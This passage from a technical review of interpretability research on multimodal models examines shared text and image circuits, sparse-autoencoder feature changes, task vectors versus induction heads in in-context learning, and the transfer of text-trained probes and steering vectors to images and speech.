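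Their results for the data part also suggest that overlap does not reliably predict whether components are interchangeable. The text and speech components for the data had almost no overlap in Qwen2-Audio. In Ultravox the overlap was above 0.40, but swapping them still reduced performance to near the random baseline. In Nikankin and colleagues' query parts, the overlap was low but the swap worked. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* likewise found almost no correlation, within a model, between how much two circuits overlap and how well one can replace the other.

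Text and image circuits can also have little overlap when only attention heads are counted. In *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models*, Pang, Hou and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to count characters in text and black stones in pictures of Go boards. For each example, they removed heads one at a time to find a minimal set the model needed. In 73.58% of cases, the text and image sets had no heads in common. This figure is hard to judge without knowing the size of the sets. For example, if each set contained two heads chosen at random from 24, 84% of pairs would have no heads in common.

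The model's behaviour is better evidence that it counts separately in the two modalities. Pang and colleagues trained it to count up to 99 in text but only up to 49 in pictures. It counted perfectly up to 99 in text, but its accuracy on pictures with 50 or more stones was zero. The model still had information about the number of stones in these pictures, because it could often tell whether a picture had as many stones as a list had characters. It apparently hadn't learned to connect large numbers of stones with the number words it used in text.

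This differs from Nikankin and colleagues' full-size models, in which the answer parts were interchangeable. But their pictures contained only a few objects, and the models had probably learned the connection for such small numbers from images as well. Repeating the swap with larger numbers would test whether the shared function extends beyond what a model was trained on in both modalities.

Some of the highest overlap figures come from comparing two related models instead of two modalities. The top text-retrieval heads of Qwen3-VL-8B largely match those of its backbone, and *Do LLMs and VLMs Share Neurons for Inference?* (2026) reports strong overlap, even among individual neurons, between Qwen2.5-VL-7B and the text model Qwen2.5-Math-7B on reasoning tasks. Most of these shared neurons are in the key matrices of the attention layers, whereas Nikankin and colleagues counted MLP neurons.

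Such results are compatible with separate text and image circuits, because they don't show which components process pictures. Nikankin and colleagues did not examine the text-only backbones, so the components that count trees in pictures could have acquired that function during multimodal training, or could already have done something similar for another text task. Testing what the heads and neurons in Qwen2-VL's image circuit did in its text backbone would help to decide between these possibilities.

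## Features added or changed by multimodal training

One neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so it is hard to tell what the neurons in an image circuit did in the text backbone. Two studies from 2026 instead split a model's activations into finer units called features, and compared the features of a text backbone with those of the multimodal model built from it. Over 96% of features kept their direction in PaliGemma 2, the only model with a full count. The studies focus on the features that changed direction, some of which respond to spatial relations or to text in images.

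### Following a feature through training

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns to reproduce a model's activations from a few active features. For an activation $x$ in the residual stream, it computes

$$h(x) = \mathrm{TopK}(E\,x + b), \qquad \hat{x} = c + \sum_f h_f(x)\, v_f$$

TopK keeps the $k$ largest values and sets the others to zero. Each feature $f$ has an activity $h_f(x)$ and a direction $v_f$, and the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ adds up the directions, each weighted by its feature's activity. Training sets the matrix $E$, the directions and the constants $b$ and $c$. The full set of directions is called the dictionary.

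Naghashyar, Batra and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning*, studied LLaVA-MORE, which has Llama 3.1 8B as its backbone. They took existing SAEs for Llama's text activations, one per layer with about 32,000 features each, and trained them further on LLaVA-MORE's activations for 50,000 pairs of images and questions. Because training starts from the old dictionary, feature 500 should still correspond to the old feature 500. The cosine between its two directions then measures how far it has turned:

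$$c_f = \cos\left(v_f^{\text{backbone}},\, v_f^{\text{multimodal}}\right)$$

A value near 1 means the feature kept its direction. In *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control*, Batra, Naghashyar and colleagues (2026) applied the method to three models. In PaliGemma 2, they also searched the whole old dictionary for the best match to each new direction. They call a feature emergent if nothing there matches it.

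Both studies also measure activity as the average of $h_f^2$ while the model answers questions about images. They call this visual energy, but they measure it on text tokens, so it can come from the question as well as the image.

### Leaving out the image tokens

In LLaVA-MORE, image tokens make up about 90% of the training data, yet both studies compare features on text tokens only. Naghashyar and colleagues chose this after training the SAEs in four ways:

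| Tokens used for training | Starting point | Millions of tokens | Mean unexplained variance | Highest value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Llama's dictionary | 3.2 | 0.5% | 3.7% |
| Image | Llama's dictionary | 28.4 | 3.7% | 12.3% |
| All | Llama's dictionary | 31.6 | 3.2% | 12.3% |
| All | Random | 31.6 | 5.0% | 19.8% |

The text-only dictionaries also stayed close to Llama's in every layer. The dictionaries trained on image tokens rotated sharply away from Llama's in early layers and resembled them only in later ones, so a feature's number no longer reliably identified it. Naghashyar and colleagues therefore compared features only on text tokens. Batra and colleagues add that text tokens still carry information about the image, because they gather it through attention.

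Comparing only text tokens may miss the largest changes, because it cannot detect new features at image tokens, where text and image circuits differed most in Nikankin and colleagues' tasks.

When an SAE is adapted to image tokens, its feature directions would probably rotate even if every weight in the backbone stayed frozen, because the projector's vectors are unlike word embeddings. The rotation therefore doesn't prove that the backbone changed. LLaVA's two training stages could help separate the effect of the new inputs from the effect of changes to the backbone, because the first stage leaves the language model unchanged. Researchers could adapt one SAE to the image tokens after the first stage and another after the second. Any difference between the two SAEs would come mainly from the second stage.

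### Spatial features and the heads that drive them

Naghashyar and colleagues call a feature adapted if its cosine is in the lowest quarter and its visual energy exceeds a small threshold. About 5% of LLaVA-MORE's million features qualify, most of them in the middle layers. To find spatial features among these, the researchers looked for ones active more often on questions with words such as "left" or "behind" than on general questions. One feature in layer 16 is active when a question is about which way something faces.

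Such a feature might respond only to the words in the question. Naghashyar and colleagues therefore replaced the questions with neutral prompts and dropped features that were no longer active. However, their example of a neutral prompt, "Describe the positions of objects in the image", also asks about spatial arrangement. Batra and colleagues later avoided direction words but still asked how the items were arranged, and they kept a feature even if it was active on only one of five prompts. The filter therefore removes features tied to particular words, but may keep features that respond to being asked about arrangement.

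Batra and colleagues later tested PaliGemma 2 by keeping the text fixed and changing the image. Substituting another picture, a grey rectangle or random pixels reduced the average activity of spatial features by 7% to 13%, and that of features related to reading text by 17% to 37%. They conclude that the features are grounded in images. The image does affect the features, but the spatial ones kept at least 87% of their activity without the right image, so most of that activity seems to come from the text.

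To test whether LLaVA-MORE uses these features, Naghashyar and colleagues removed their directions from the stream at text tokens:

$$y \leftarrow y - (y^\top v_f)\,v_f$$

VSR is a set of yes-or-no questions about spatial relations in pictures. Removing any one of the six features in the paper's main results lowered VSR accuracy on the matching relation by 8 to 16 points, but lowered accuracy on general questions by less than one point.

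Batra and colleagues' figures for ten LLaVA-MORE features match those in the earlier paper's appendix to two decimal places, but the two papers describe different procedures. The earlier paper describes removing the direction in one layer, with random features as the control. The later one describes removing it in every layer and, as the control, removing the same feature on questions about non-spatial relations. At least one description is probably wrong, so it's unclear how strong the intervention was.

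Naghashyar and colleagues then used gradients to estimate which attention heads drive the features. They compared normal runs with runs in which an average image embedding replaced every image token. Heads 1 and 18 in layer 13 scored highly for an "in front of" feature in layer 15 and for an "at the back of" feature in layer 20. For an "above" feature in layer 7, the top head was in layer 5. For questions about what is on top of something, head 1 in layer 13 attended to the relevant part of the picture, while the lowest-ranked heads did not.

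The highest scores are in the middle layers, partly because only heads in the same or earlier layers can affect a feature. Naghashyar and colleagues did not knock out these heads or check what they did in Llama 3.1 8B. The heads could have been inherited, like many of the retrieval heads in Qwen3-VL-8B, even if the features they feed have changed direction.

### Changing features in three models

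Batra and colleagues found adapted and spatial features in all three of their models. The last column gives the average change in VSR accuracy when they removed one of the strongest spatial features.

| Model | Backbone | All features | Adapted | Spatial | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-MORE | Llama 3.1 8B | 1,024,000 | 51,000 (5%) | 711 | −10.1 points |
| PaliGemma 2 | Gemma 2 2B | 416,000 | 85,000 (20%) | about 1,400 | −12.3 points |
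| InternVL3.5-2B | Qwen3-1.7B | 918,000 | 123,000 (13%) | about 2,800 (estimated) | −14.6 points |

These averages cover only the features with the largest effects. Removing ten random features from PaliGemma 2 lowered accuracy by 0.5 points on average and 2.0 at most. If random effects are roughly normally distributed with that spread, the largest of 1,400 would be a drop of about 3 points, so selection exaggerates the averages but doesn't fully explain them.

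Choosing features whose directions had changed also made the effects of removing them more specific. When Batra and colleagues selected PaliGemma 2 features just for being more active on spatial questions, removing them lowered accuracy on general questions by 26 points. When they applied all their filters, that accuracy fell by only 0.1 points. The discarded features are presumably used in many tasks and changed little during training on images.

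The method also found features in PaliGemma 2 for reading text and for unsafe requests. Removing one of the top five text-reading features lowered accuracy on the matching kind of text by 10 to 28 points. For unsafe requests that depend on a picture, removing the top feature in each of six categories lowered the attack success rate by 18 to 28 points. A minority of candidate safety features made the output collapse instead of causing a refusal, and Batra and colleagues had to filter these out afterwards.

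Adding features helped much less than removing them hurt. Adding one spatial direction to the stream raised VSR accuracy by 2.6 points, and adding ten raised it by 3.7. A standard steering method, which adds the average difference between activations on positive and negative examples, raised accuracy by 9.0 points. Applying that method in several layers raised it by 10.8, and also adding the feature's direction brought the gain to 12.6. So the SAE features contribute only a small part of the improvement.

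### How many features changed

The adapted sets make the change look larger than it probably is. Their definition includes the quarter of features with the lowest cosines, however little those features turned. Batra and colleagues' matching of the whole PaliGemma 2 dictionary gives a different result:

| Outcome | Share of features | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Kept its direction | 96.41% | 410,709 |
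| Turned, but still matches its old direction best | 3.36% | 14,295 |
| Matches a different old feature best | 0.00% | 0 |
| Emergent | 0.23% | 971 |

Only 15,266 features changed direction or emerged, compared with about 85,000 in the adapted set. By this count, at least 82% of the adapted features kept their direction.

Features also shift at random when an SAE is retrained. Batra and colleagues retrained the SAEs for eight layers of PaliGemma 2 with a different random seed and data order. The average cosine between the two versions of a feature was 0.93, an angle of about 22 degrees, and 16% of features were below 0.9. The cutoff for the adapted set was 0.881, or 28 degrees, so noise may account for much of the apparent change in features near the cutoff. The ten spatial features that Batra and colleagues highlight were more stable, with an average cosine of 0.98.

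The 96% may also be too high. A feature that is never active on the training data gets no gradient, so it keeps its old direction. Nearly half the features had no visual energy, so many of those counted as kept may not have been tested.

### When an old feature looks new

A feature can seem new because the old dictionary missed it. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) demonstrated this problem in a related method, the crosscoder, which learns one dictionary for two models. Each feature has one activity shared by both models and a separate direction for each. If the direction for the original model has zero length, the feature appears to exist only in the fine-tuned one. In a comparison of the text model Gemma 2 2B with its chat version, a standard crosscoder identified 3,176 such features, but most were not specific to the chat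 version.

The cause is a penalty that keeps the number of active features low:

$$f_j\left(\|d_j^{\text{base}}\| + \|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|\right)$$

Here $f_j$ is the activity of feature $j$, and the two $d_j$ are its directions. Suppose a feature has strength $s$ in one model, and training sets the length $d$ to minimise $(s-d)^2 + d$. The best length is $s - 0.5$, or zero if that is negative. A feature with strength 2 in the chat model and 0.4 in the original gets lengths of 1.5 and 0, so it seems absent from the original model even though it is present there.

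The penalty can also split a feature in two. The penalty is the same for one shared feature as for two separate ones, each with a direction for only one model, so training does not favor the shared one. Minder and colleagues largely avoided both problems by replacing the penalty with a fixed budget of active features.

Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) argue in *Delta-Crosscoder* that training uses a crosscoder's fixed capacity on frequent features that both models share, and so misses rare changes. To correct this, they add a loss term for the difference between the two models' activations.

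The multimodal studies do not use crosscoders, so these errors do not directly apply to them. But Gemma 2 2B may already have had some of the 971 emergent features, even if its SAE lacked the capacity to represent them. Questions about pictures contain phrases such as "to the left of" far more often than ordinary text does. Further SAE training on such questions could shift a feature towards representing that phrase even if the language model had not changed.

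Neither study reports a control for this, which would train the same SAE further on the *backbone's* activations for the same questions, without the pictures. The repeated seeds address a different problem, unstable training, while the matching addresses renumbered features and the random-feature removals address damage from the intervention itself.

Batra and colleagues tested an earlier checkpoint of PaliGemma 2, from before instruction tuning. Removing the ten spatial directions lowered its accuracy by 3.2 points on average, compared with 12.3 in the finished model. They conclude that the model acquired these features mainly through multimodal fine-tuning rather than inheriting them from the backbone. But the earlier checkpoint already has an image encoder and a projector, so it isn't the text backbone. It may also answer spatial questions less accurately, which would leave less accuracy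 to lose. Removing the directions from Gemma 2 2B while it answers written questions about positions would test inheritance more directly.

### Tracing a picture of Mars

SAEs can show that a feature exists but not how earlier features produce it. In *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) traced these connections in Gemma-3-4B-it with transcoders. A transcoder resembles an SAE but learns to predict an MLP's output from its input, so it can replace the MLP. Yang and colleagues trained one for each of the model's 34 layers on a mixture of text and images.

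For a single prompt, they then froze the attention patterns and other nonlinear steps at their actual values. The contribution of feature $s$ to a later feature $t$ becomes a simple product:

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\; \big(f_{\text{dec}}^{(s)}\big)^{\top} J\; f_{\text{enc}}^{(t)}$$

Here $a_s$ is the activity of $s$, $f_{\text{dec}}^{(s)}$ is the direction it adds to the stream, $J$ describes how the frozen model carries that direction to $t$, and $f_{\text{enc}}^{(t)}$ contains the input weights of $t$. If the activity of $s$ is 2 and the rest of the product is 0.5, $s$ adds 1 to the input of $t$. These contributions form an attribution graph from the input tokens to the possible next words. Extra nodes represent whatever the transcoders fail to reproduce. Yang and colleagues grouped related features by hand to make the circuit readable.

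In one example, the model completes "This is the planet" after a picture of Mars. A general visual feature for planets feeds into more specific ones, which in turn feed into a feature that responds to both the word "Mars" and the planet's appearance. This feature contributes most to the answer. When Yang and colleagues suppressed the visual features for Mars in the middle layers and activated those for Earth, the later features and the output became related to Earth. The planet features also activated features for rockets and space shuttles, although the picture contained neither.

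Yang and colleagues found features that combine visual and textual meaning only from around layer 20 onward, while most features in earlier layers belonged to one modality. Numerals may be an exception, because a picture of an unfinished sum activated a lower-layer feature for numbers from 0 to 5. Some features in high layers still responded to visual appearance. For example, a picture of a sea otter strongly activated a feature for sea lions.

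Merging at this depth fits Nikankin and colleagues' idea that image tokens become text-like in later layers. But the layer number comes from examples that people interpreted in one model, and Yang and colleagues judged the interventions by inspecting the output. Because the attention patterns are frozen, the graph can't explain why a head attended to one part of the picture. It also doesn't show whether the joint Mars feature began as a text feature that pictures came to activate or formed during multimodal training.

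The transcoder results also complicate the claim that image activations are hard to split into features. Yang and colleagues' transcoders left less variance unexplained when trained on text and images than when trained on text alone. This does not necessarily contradict the SAE results, because transcoders predict MLP outputs and each error figure comes from a different dataset. But it suggests that the poor fit on LLaVA-MORE's image tokens may be partly due to how those SAEs were trained.

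### Comparison with text-only fine-tuning

Minder and colleagues summarise earlier work on text models as showing that fine-tuning mostly adjusts existing mechanisms, with the changes often concentrated in the upper layers. Kassem and colleagues describe the literature the same way, but Minder and colleagues caution that conclusive evidence is still lacking.

The PaliGemma 2 dictionary fits this pattern, with most features keeping their direction and very few new ones appearing. The layers where features change may differ, however, since LLaVA-MORE's adapted features are most common in the middle layers and become rarer towards the output. This would make sense if text tokens collect visual information in the middle of the model, a step that text-only fine-tuning does not require. The similarity also applies only to text tokens. Text-only fine-tuning introduces no new kind of input vector,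 so it has no equivalent of the early-layer image tokens, which the old dictionary fits worst.

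## Task vectors and text shortcuts as other explanations of in-context learning

A model can benefit from examples without matching the query to any of them. It may identify the task from the examples and then apply what it learned in training, or it may imitate the text of the examples without using their pictures. A higher score with examples is therefore weak evidence that the model uses the induction circuit on pictures.

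### What a task vector carries

A task vector is an activation that encodes the task shown by a prompt's examples, such as naming a country's capital. If researchers insert it while the model processes a prompt without examples, the model often still performs the task. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) studied function-vector heads, the attention heads that produce such vectors, in 12 language models.

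To find these heads, they average each head's output over normal prompts for one task. They then shuffle the labels in other prompts, so that the examples no longer show the task, and replace the head's output with the average. The head's score is the resulting rise in the probability of the right answer $y$:

$$S_{\mathrm{FV}}(a) = p(y \mid \tilde{P},\ a := \bar{a}^{\,t}) - p(y \mid \tilde{P})$$

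Here $\tilde{P}$ is the shuffled prompt and $\bar{a}^{\,t}$ is the average output of head $a$ on task $t$. Summing the average outputs of the top 2% of heads gives a single vector for the task. Adding this vector restored most of the normal accuracy on shuffled prompts in most of the models.

Averaging removes whatever varies from prompt to prompt. If one prompt calls Italy "wug" and the next calls it "dax", the average cannot contain the right label for either. An induction head does the opposite, because it copies a label from the current prompt and needs no knowledge of the task. Suppose a prompt gives labels for Greece and Italy and then asks about a country:

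| Labels for Greece and Italy | Query | Induction predicts | A task vector predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| dax, wug | Italy | wug | Either label |
| Athens, Rome | Italy | Rome | Rome |
| Athens, Rome | Japan | No answer, since nothing matches | Tokyo |
| Rome, Athens | Italy | Athens | Rome, if it still encodes "capital" |

The second row cannot distinguish the two mechanisms, although many ordinary few-shot prompts look like it.

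Real heads may fall somewhere in between. An induction head that matches loosely might treat Japan as similar to Greece and Italy, and attend to both labels. If it copied a whole label, the model would answer "Athens" or "Rome". If its $W_O W_V$ extracted only what the labels have in common, it would write a task vector, something like "capital city". IndStrength would be the same in both cases.

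### Which heads drive few-shot accuracy

Yin and Steinhardt removed induction heads and function-vector heads from models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters by replacing each head's output with its mean. They tested the models on 19 text tasks with ten examples each. Removing function-vector heads lowered accuracy more than removing induction heads, especially in larger models. In the smallest model, removing either kind had similar effects.

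Some heads rank high on both measures, which could make induction heads look more important than they are. Yin and Steinhardt therefore repeated the experiment, keeping the top 2% of function-vector heads in place when they removed induction heads, and vice versa. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads now lowered accuracy only about as much as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads still lowered accuracy substantially.

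This is good evidence that few-shot accuracy does not depend on pure induction heads in these models, but weaker evidence that function-vector heads work without induction. In seven of the 12 models, the top 2% of induction heads and the top 2% of function-vector heads had no heads in common, so the exclusion made no difference until more than 2% of heads were removed. In most models, the top function-vector heads were also at around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction. Their induction scores may still be low, since most heads do very little induction, but the exclusion does not remove this overlap.

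The choice of tasks also favours function vectors. Yin and Steinhardt say that the answer to the query is not in the prompt, so the model cannot copy it. There must be exceptions, such as sorting news stories into a few topics. Their result is about what one would expect from the "Japan" row of the table, and it does not show which heads matter when labels are arbitrary.

Olsson and colleagues reached a different conclusion partly because they measured in-context learning by the drop in loss over a text, not by few-shot accuracy. In their small attention-only models, removing most heads other than induction heads raised this measure, because it made ordinary prediction worse and left more room for context to improve it. When Yin and Steinhardt used the same measure in models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads had the larger effect.

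Later work supports this distinction but shows that the balance between the two kinds of heads can shift. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl, Maile and colleagues, 2026) compared three models trained on the same 100 billion tokens. One was an ordinary 36-layer model with about 3 billion parameters. A "grown" model started with four layers and repeatedly duplicated its middle layers until it had 36, while a "looped" model ran one block of eight layers twice. In all three, removing function-vector heads lowered few-shot scores more than removing induction heads did, while removing induction heads did more harm to the loss-based measure. During training, few-shot scores rose as the loss-based measure fell.

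When Kapl and colleagues removed larger shares of the induction heads, however, the grown and looped models lost more few-shot performance than the ordinary one. Ten of the grown model's 12 strongest induction heads descended from just two heads in its original four layers. They trained each model only once, so the size of the difference between the designs is uncertain. Still, the importance of induction heads seems to depend on how a model acquires its layers, not just on its size.

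Induction heads may also matter for how function-vector heads develop. In the models that Yin and Steinhardt followed through training, induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 steps and function-vector heads after about 16,000. Many function-vector heads had high induction scores early in training, which then declined. Yin and Steinhardt never saw function-vector heads become induction heads. They suggest that induction helps models develop the more complex function-vector mechanism, but they did not test this by suppressing induction heads during training.

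None of these head ablations used images. If the results carry over to images, a model that names the capital for a picture of a flag probably relies mainly on function-vector heads, while a model that learns made-up names for pictures still has to match each picture to an example. Huang and colleagues used made-up names in their Qwen2.5-VL-3B knockout, so a task vector alone cannot explain the model's above-chance accuracy. But they chose the heads by attention, and some of those heads may also write task vectors. Repeating the knockout with the top function-vector heads left in place would show how much of the lost accuracy is due to induction.

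### A text task vector on an image query

Task vectors taken from text examples can also work on image queries. Luo, Darrell and Bar (2024), in *Vision-Language Models Create Cross-Modal Task Representations*, were apparently the first to show this. They gave three models five text examples of a task, such as countries with their capitals, and saved the residual stream at the colon before the last answer. They then inserted this vector at the same layer and position in a prompt containing only a picture, such as a flag. The table shows average accuracy on image queries over six tasks. Always giving the most common answer from the examples would score 0.14.

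| Model | Text examples in the prompt | Vector from text examples | Image examples in the prompt | Vector from image examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 0.18 | 0.32 | – | – |
| Mantis-Fuyu | 0.09 | 0.31 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| Idefics2 | 0.18 | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.31 |

Without examples or a vector, accuracy was at most 0.01. The vector therefore encodes the task, and the later layers can apply it to an image. This holds even in Mantis-Fuyu, which learned text and images jointly, so a shared task representation does not require a separate text backbone.

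Luo and colleagues also conclude that text examples can work better than image examples. For Idefics2, this depends on one task, giving the word for a young animal, where the text vector scored 0.62 and image examples in the prompt scored 0.12. Over the other five tasks, image examples scored slightly higher, at 0.49 to 0.48.

The test with the text backbones is more relevant to inheritance. Task vectors taken from the backbones of LLaVA-1.5 and Idefics2 reached accuracies of 0.37 and 0.52 on image queries in the finished models, at least as high as the multimodal models' own text vectors. For the same examples, vectors from the backbone and the finished model had cosine similarities of 0.95 and 0.89, compared with 0.58 for mismatched vectors. Multimodal training thus largely preserved how these models encode tasks.

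But Luo and colleagues moved the whole residual stream at one position, so the experiment doesn't show which heads wrote the vectors. It also doesn't show whether the same heads write them for text and image examples, although in Idefics2 the vectors from both clustered by task rather than modality. Instructions without examples also produced usable vectors, and in Idefics2 these worked about as well as vectors from five examples when capitalisation was ignored. An instruction contains no example for an induction head to copy from, so at least some cross-modal task vectors can form without induction from examples.

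For known relations, this is a serious alternative to the induction account, and it also reuses what the backbone learned. A model could inherit the ability to learn from image examples without inheriting an induction circuit that works on images.

### When the text of the examples is enough

*What Makes Multimodal In-Context Learning Work?* (Bertini Baldassini, Shukor and colleagues, 2024) reports that the example images had little or no influence on models such as IDEFICS and OpenFlamingo. Even when the examples had pictures similar to the query, the models did no better than a simple majority vote among the example answers. This vote can work well because similar pictures often have the same answer. If three of four retrieved examples have the answer "pizza", then "pizza" is a good guess even without using the images.

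Chen, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Can Multimodal Large Language Models Truly Perform Multimodal In-Context Learning?*, found that removing or blanking the example images hardly changed scores on four standard datasets. But removing the query image eliminated up to half the performance on visual questions and nearly all of it on captioning. Replacing the example answers with random words reduced scores to almost zero. This result doesn't show whether the model copied those words or no longer understood the task, because either would make almost all its answers wrong.

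The architecture partly explains this. In Flamingo-style models, each text token can attend directly only to the image just before it, so information from an example image has to reach the query through the text of that example. But Chen, Han and colleagues saw a similar pattern in Qwen-VL, which does not have this restriction.

These results limit the claim that models match pictures, but the models may still use induction heads. If every example asks "What food is this?", an induction head could match the words of the question and copy an earlier answer. The original text circuit would then operate on a multimodal prompt without having learned anything about images.

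Results from other tasks show that some models do use the example images. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *True Multimodal In-Context Learning Needs Attention to the Visual Context*, built a benchmark called TrueMICL whose tasks are meant to be unsolvable without them. In one, the model has to discover that it should multiply the two numbers to which a clock's hands point. These are Qwen2-VL's scores on TrueMICL and on VQAv2, with four random examples:

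| Task | No examples | Text of the examples only | Full examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| VQAv2 | 78.6% | 78.7% | 79.1% |
| Operator induction | 13.7% | 18.7% | 67.3% |
| Clock arithmetic | 24.0% | 27.7% | 31.0% |
| Outlier detection | 41.3% | 46.3% | 86.7% |
| CLEVR counting | 34.3% | 41.7% | 86.0% |
| Sudoku | 88.0% | 90.0% | 93.3% |
| Palindromes | 30.3% | 38.3% | 96.0% |
| Character classification | 23.0% | 24.3% | 83.3% |

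On VQAv2, examples add only half a point, so there is almost no in-context learning to explain. On five of the seven TrueMICL tasks, the example images add at least 40 points. The example text accounts for only about 11% of Qwen2-VL's average gain on the benchmark. Idefics3 and Phi-3.5-Vision gain less, but images still account for about four fifths of their improvement. "Text-driven" therefore does not describe all multimodal in-context learning.

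Even so, most of these tasks require working out a rule, not copying a label. Character classification comes closest to an induction task.

More examples don't reliably help newer models find rules either. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Multimodal In-Context Learning via Inductive-Deductive Reasoning*, gave six models up to three examples with similar content. All six improved on ordinary visual questions, where copying a common answer could help. On the visual logic puzzles of MMIQ, Gemini 3.1 Pro rose from 42.4% to 46.3%, while Qwen3-VL-8B fell from 32.3% to 27.2%. In a separate test where the models had to explain their reasoning, Qwen3-VL-8B answered 25.2% correctly with one example, which is about chance for four options. It stated the correct rule in only about a tenth of those cases.

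### Tests that a text shortcut cannot pass

Models may still use shortcuts on unfamiliar tasks. Qwen2-VL can solve TrueMICL's Sudoku task without the example images, although the benchmark's design rule is that tasks should require them. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) says it is still contested whether models genuinely learn from example images. It criticises an earlier test that models could pass by learning from the example answers to flip labels or reply "I don't know".

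To rule out these other explanations, each prompt should use new made-up labels, and each label should appear equally often so that picking the most common one doesn't help. The question must be worded the same way throughout, so that only the pictures show which example matches.

Swapping the example pictures gives an exact check on whether a model uses them. Suppose a prompt labels a picture of a ball "dax" and a picture of a key "wug", then shows another key. The right answer is "wug", but it becomes "dax" if the two example pictures trade places and everything else stays the same. A model that ignores the example pictures gives the same answer both times, so its accuracy over such pairs cannot exceed 50%. A vector that encodes only "answer with one of these names" has the same limit. Unlike blanking the images, swapping them keeps the input natural.

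A model that passes must connect the query picture to the right example, but it could use heads other than the induction heads found on text. Knocking out those induction heads on swapped pairs, while leaving the strongest function-vector heads in place, would test the induction explanation more directly than the accuracy comparisons here.

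## Whether findings made on text hold for images and speech

Findings about a text backbone should also hold for images and speech where the multimodal model uses circuits inherited from that backbone, but some should fail where it processes images or speech separately. Tests from 2025 and 2026 found both outcomes, sometimes at different layers of the same model.

### What each kind of sharing predicts

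Researchers most want to reuse probes, steering vectors and circuit diagrams. A probe is a simple classifier that uses a model's activations to predict something, such as whether a request is harmful. A steering vector changes a model's behaviour when researchers add it to the residual stream.

Suppose harmful requests have $c = 1$ and harmless ones $c = -1$, and the average activation in modality $m$ is $\mu_m + c\,u_m$. A linear probe with weights $w$ and constant $b$ then gives an average score of

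$$w^\top(\mu_m + c\,u_m) + b = (w^\top\mu_m + b) + c\,w^\top u_m$$

The product $w^\top u_m$ determines whether harmful requests score higher than harmless ones, while $w^\top\mu_m + b$ shifts all the scores by the same amount. For example, a probe trained on text might give harmful text a score of 2 and harmless text −2, with a cutoff at 0. If every image prompt scores 3 points higher, harmful ones get 5 and harmless ones get 1. The probe still ranks harmful prompts above harmless ones, but it flags all of them because both scores are above the cutoff.

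A steering vector works on image prompts if later layers respond to it as they do on text. This can happen even if the image doesn't produce that vector, so successful steering is weak evidence that the model normally uses the vector to represent images. Removing the vector's direction from the activations is a stronger test, because this should have a specific effect only if the model was already using that direction.

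| What text and images share | Probe trained on text | Steering vector from text | Circuit diagram made on text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Components only | May fail, since the same heads can carry different vectors | May fail | Names the right components, but their roles may differ |
| Function only | May fail | May fail | Describes the right steps, but names the wrong components |
| Representation only | Ranks inputs correctly, but may need a new cutoff | Works if later layers use the vector the same way | May fail |
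| Origin only | May fail | May fail | Suggests where to look |

### Probes trained on text

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Local or Escalate?*, trained probes to predict whether a speech model would answer a question wrongly. They presented 600 questions as text and as synthetic speech, trained a probe for each layer on the text activations, and tested it on the speech activations. They report AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen right one. Chance is 0.5.

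In MiniCPM-o 4.5, the AUC was 0.54 to 0.60 in the first nine layers and 0.81 to 0.87 from layer 19 onward. On 200 human recordings of new questions, it was 0.76 to 0.80 in two of the later layers. The best layers of MiniCPM-o 2.6 and Qwen2.5-Omni reached AUCs of 0.80 and 0.83.

The text probe did not transfer to speech in Freeze-Omni, where it never exceeded 0.60, even though the language model stayed frozen during speech training and so kept its original circuits. This fits the first row of the table, since unchanged components can process speech and text as different vectors. Freeze-Omni's speech activations may also not contain the information at all, which could be tested by training a probe on them.

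The transfer in later layers may occur because the model converts speech into a text-like form. *Interleaved Speech Language Models Latently Work In Text* (2026) applied the output matrix to intermediate activations and found that activations from speech inputs mostly predicted text tokens between layers 2 and 25, and speech tokens before and after that. But this shift comes much earlier than the one in MiniCPM-o 4.5, so text-like activations may not be enough for every probe to transfer.

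*Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* (2026) argues that text and images share representations even in the earliest layers. The method adjusts an image until its activations match those for a word such as "Jupiter", then checks whether another model recognises Jupiter in the result. This shows that *some* image of Jupiter matches the word, but ordinary photographs of Jupiter might not. Predicting mistakes with a probe also requires more than matching representations of objects.

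Multimodal training can make a probe fail even on text. He and colleagues trained probes on other kinds of typed questions and tested them on typed maths problems. At the final layer, the AUC was 0.958 in the backbone, Qwen3-8B, but 0.366 in MiniCPM-o 4.5, which means the probe ranked most pairs the wrong way round. A probe trained and tested on speech still reached 0.936 at the same layer of MiniCPM-o 4.5. The researchers suspect that, for text input, the late layers had been repurposed for deciding when to speak. When they moved the weights of the last eight layers halfway back to the backbone's values, the AUC at the second-to-last layer rose from 0.347 to 0.634, but the model no longer ended its turns.

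Other properties of text processing seem to stay the same when models are also trained on images. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) probed how models represent code that draws shapes, and found no more visual structure in decoders trained with images than in their text-only counterparts. Researchers therefore have to test each finding separately, including on text.

### Steering vectors from text

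Gan, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Steering Vectors Can Improve Visual Understanding in Multimodal Large Language Models*, took vectors from three text backbones and added them to the multimodal versions. To get a vector for spatial relations, they subtracted the average activation of other words from that of words such as "left". They chose the layer and strength on 500 to 600 image questions and tested the result on 150 others:

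| Model | Accuracy without steering | Steering text tokens | Steering image tokens | Steering both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma2-3B | 76.0% | +7.3 | +2.7 | +5.3 |
| PaliGemma2-10B | 79.3% | +4.0 | −0.7 | +4.0 |
| Idefics3-8B | 73.3% | +6.7 | +3.3 | +7.3 |

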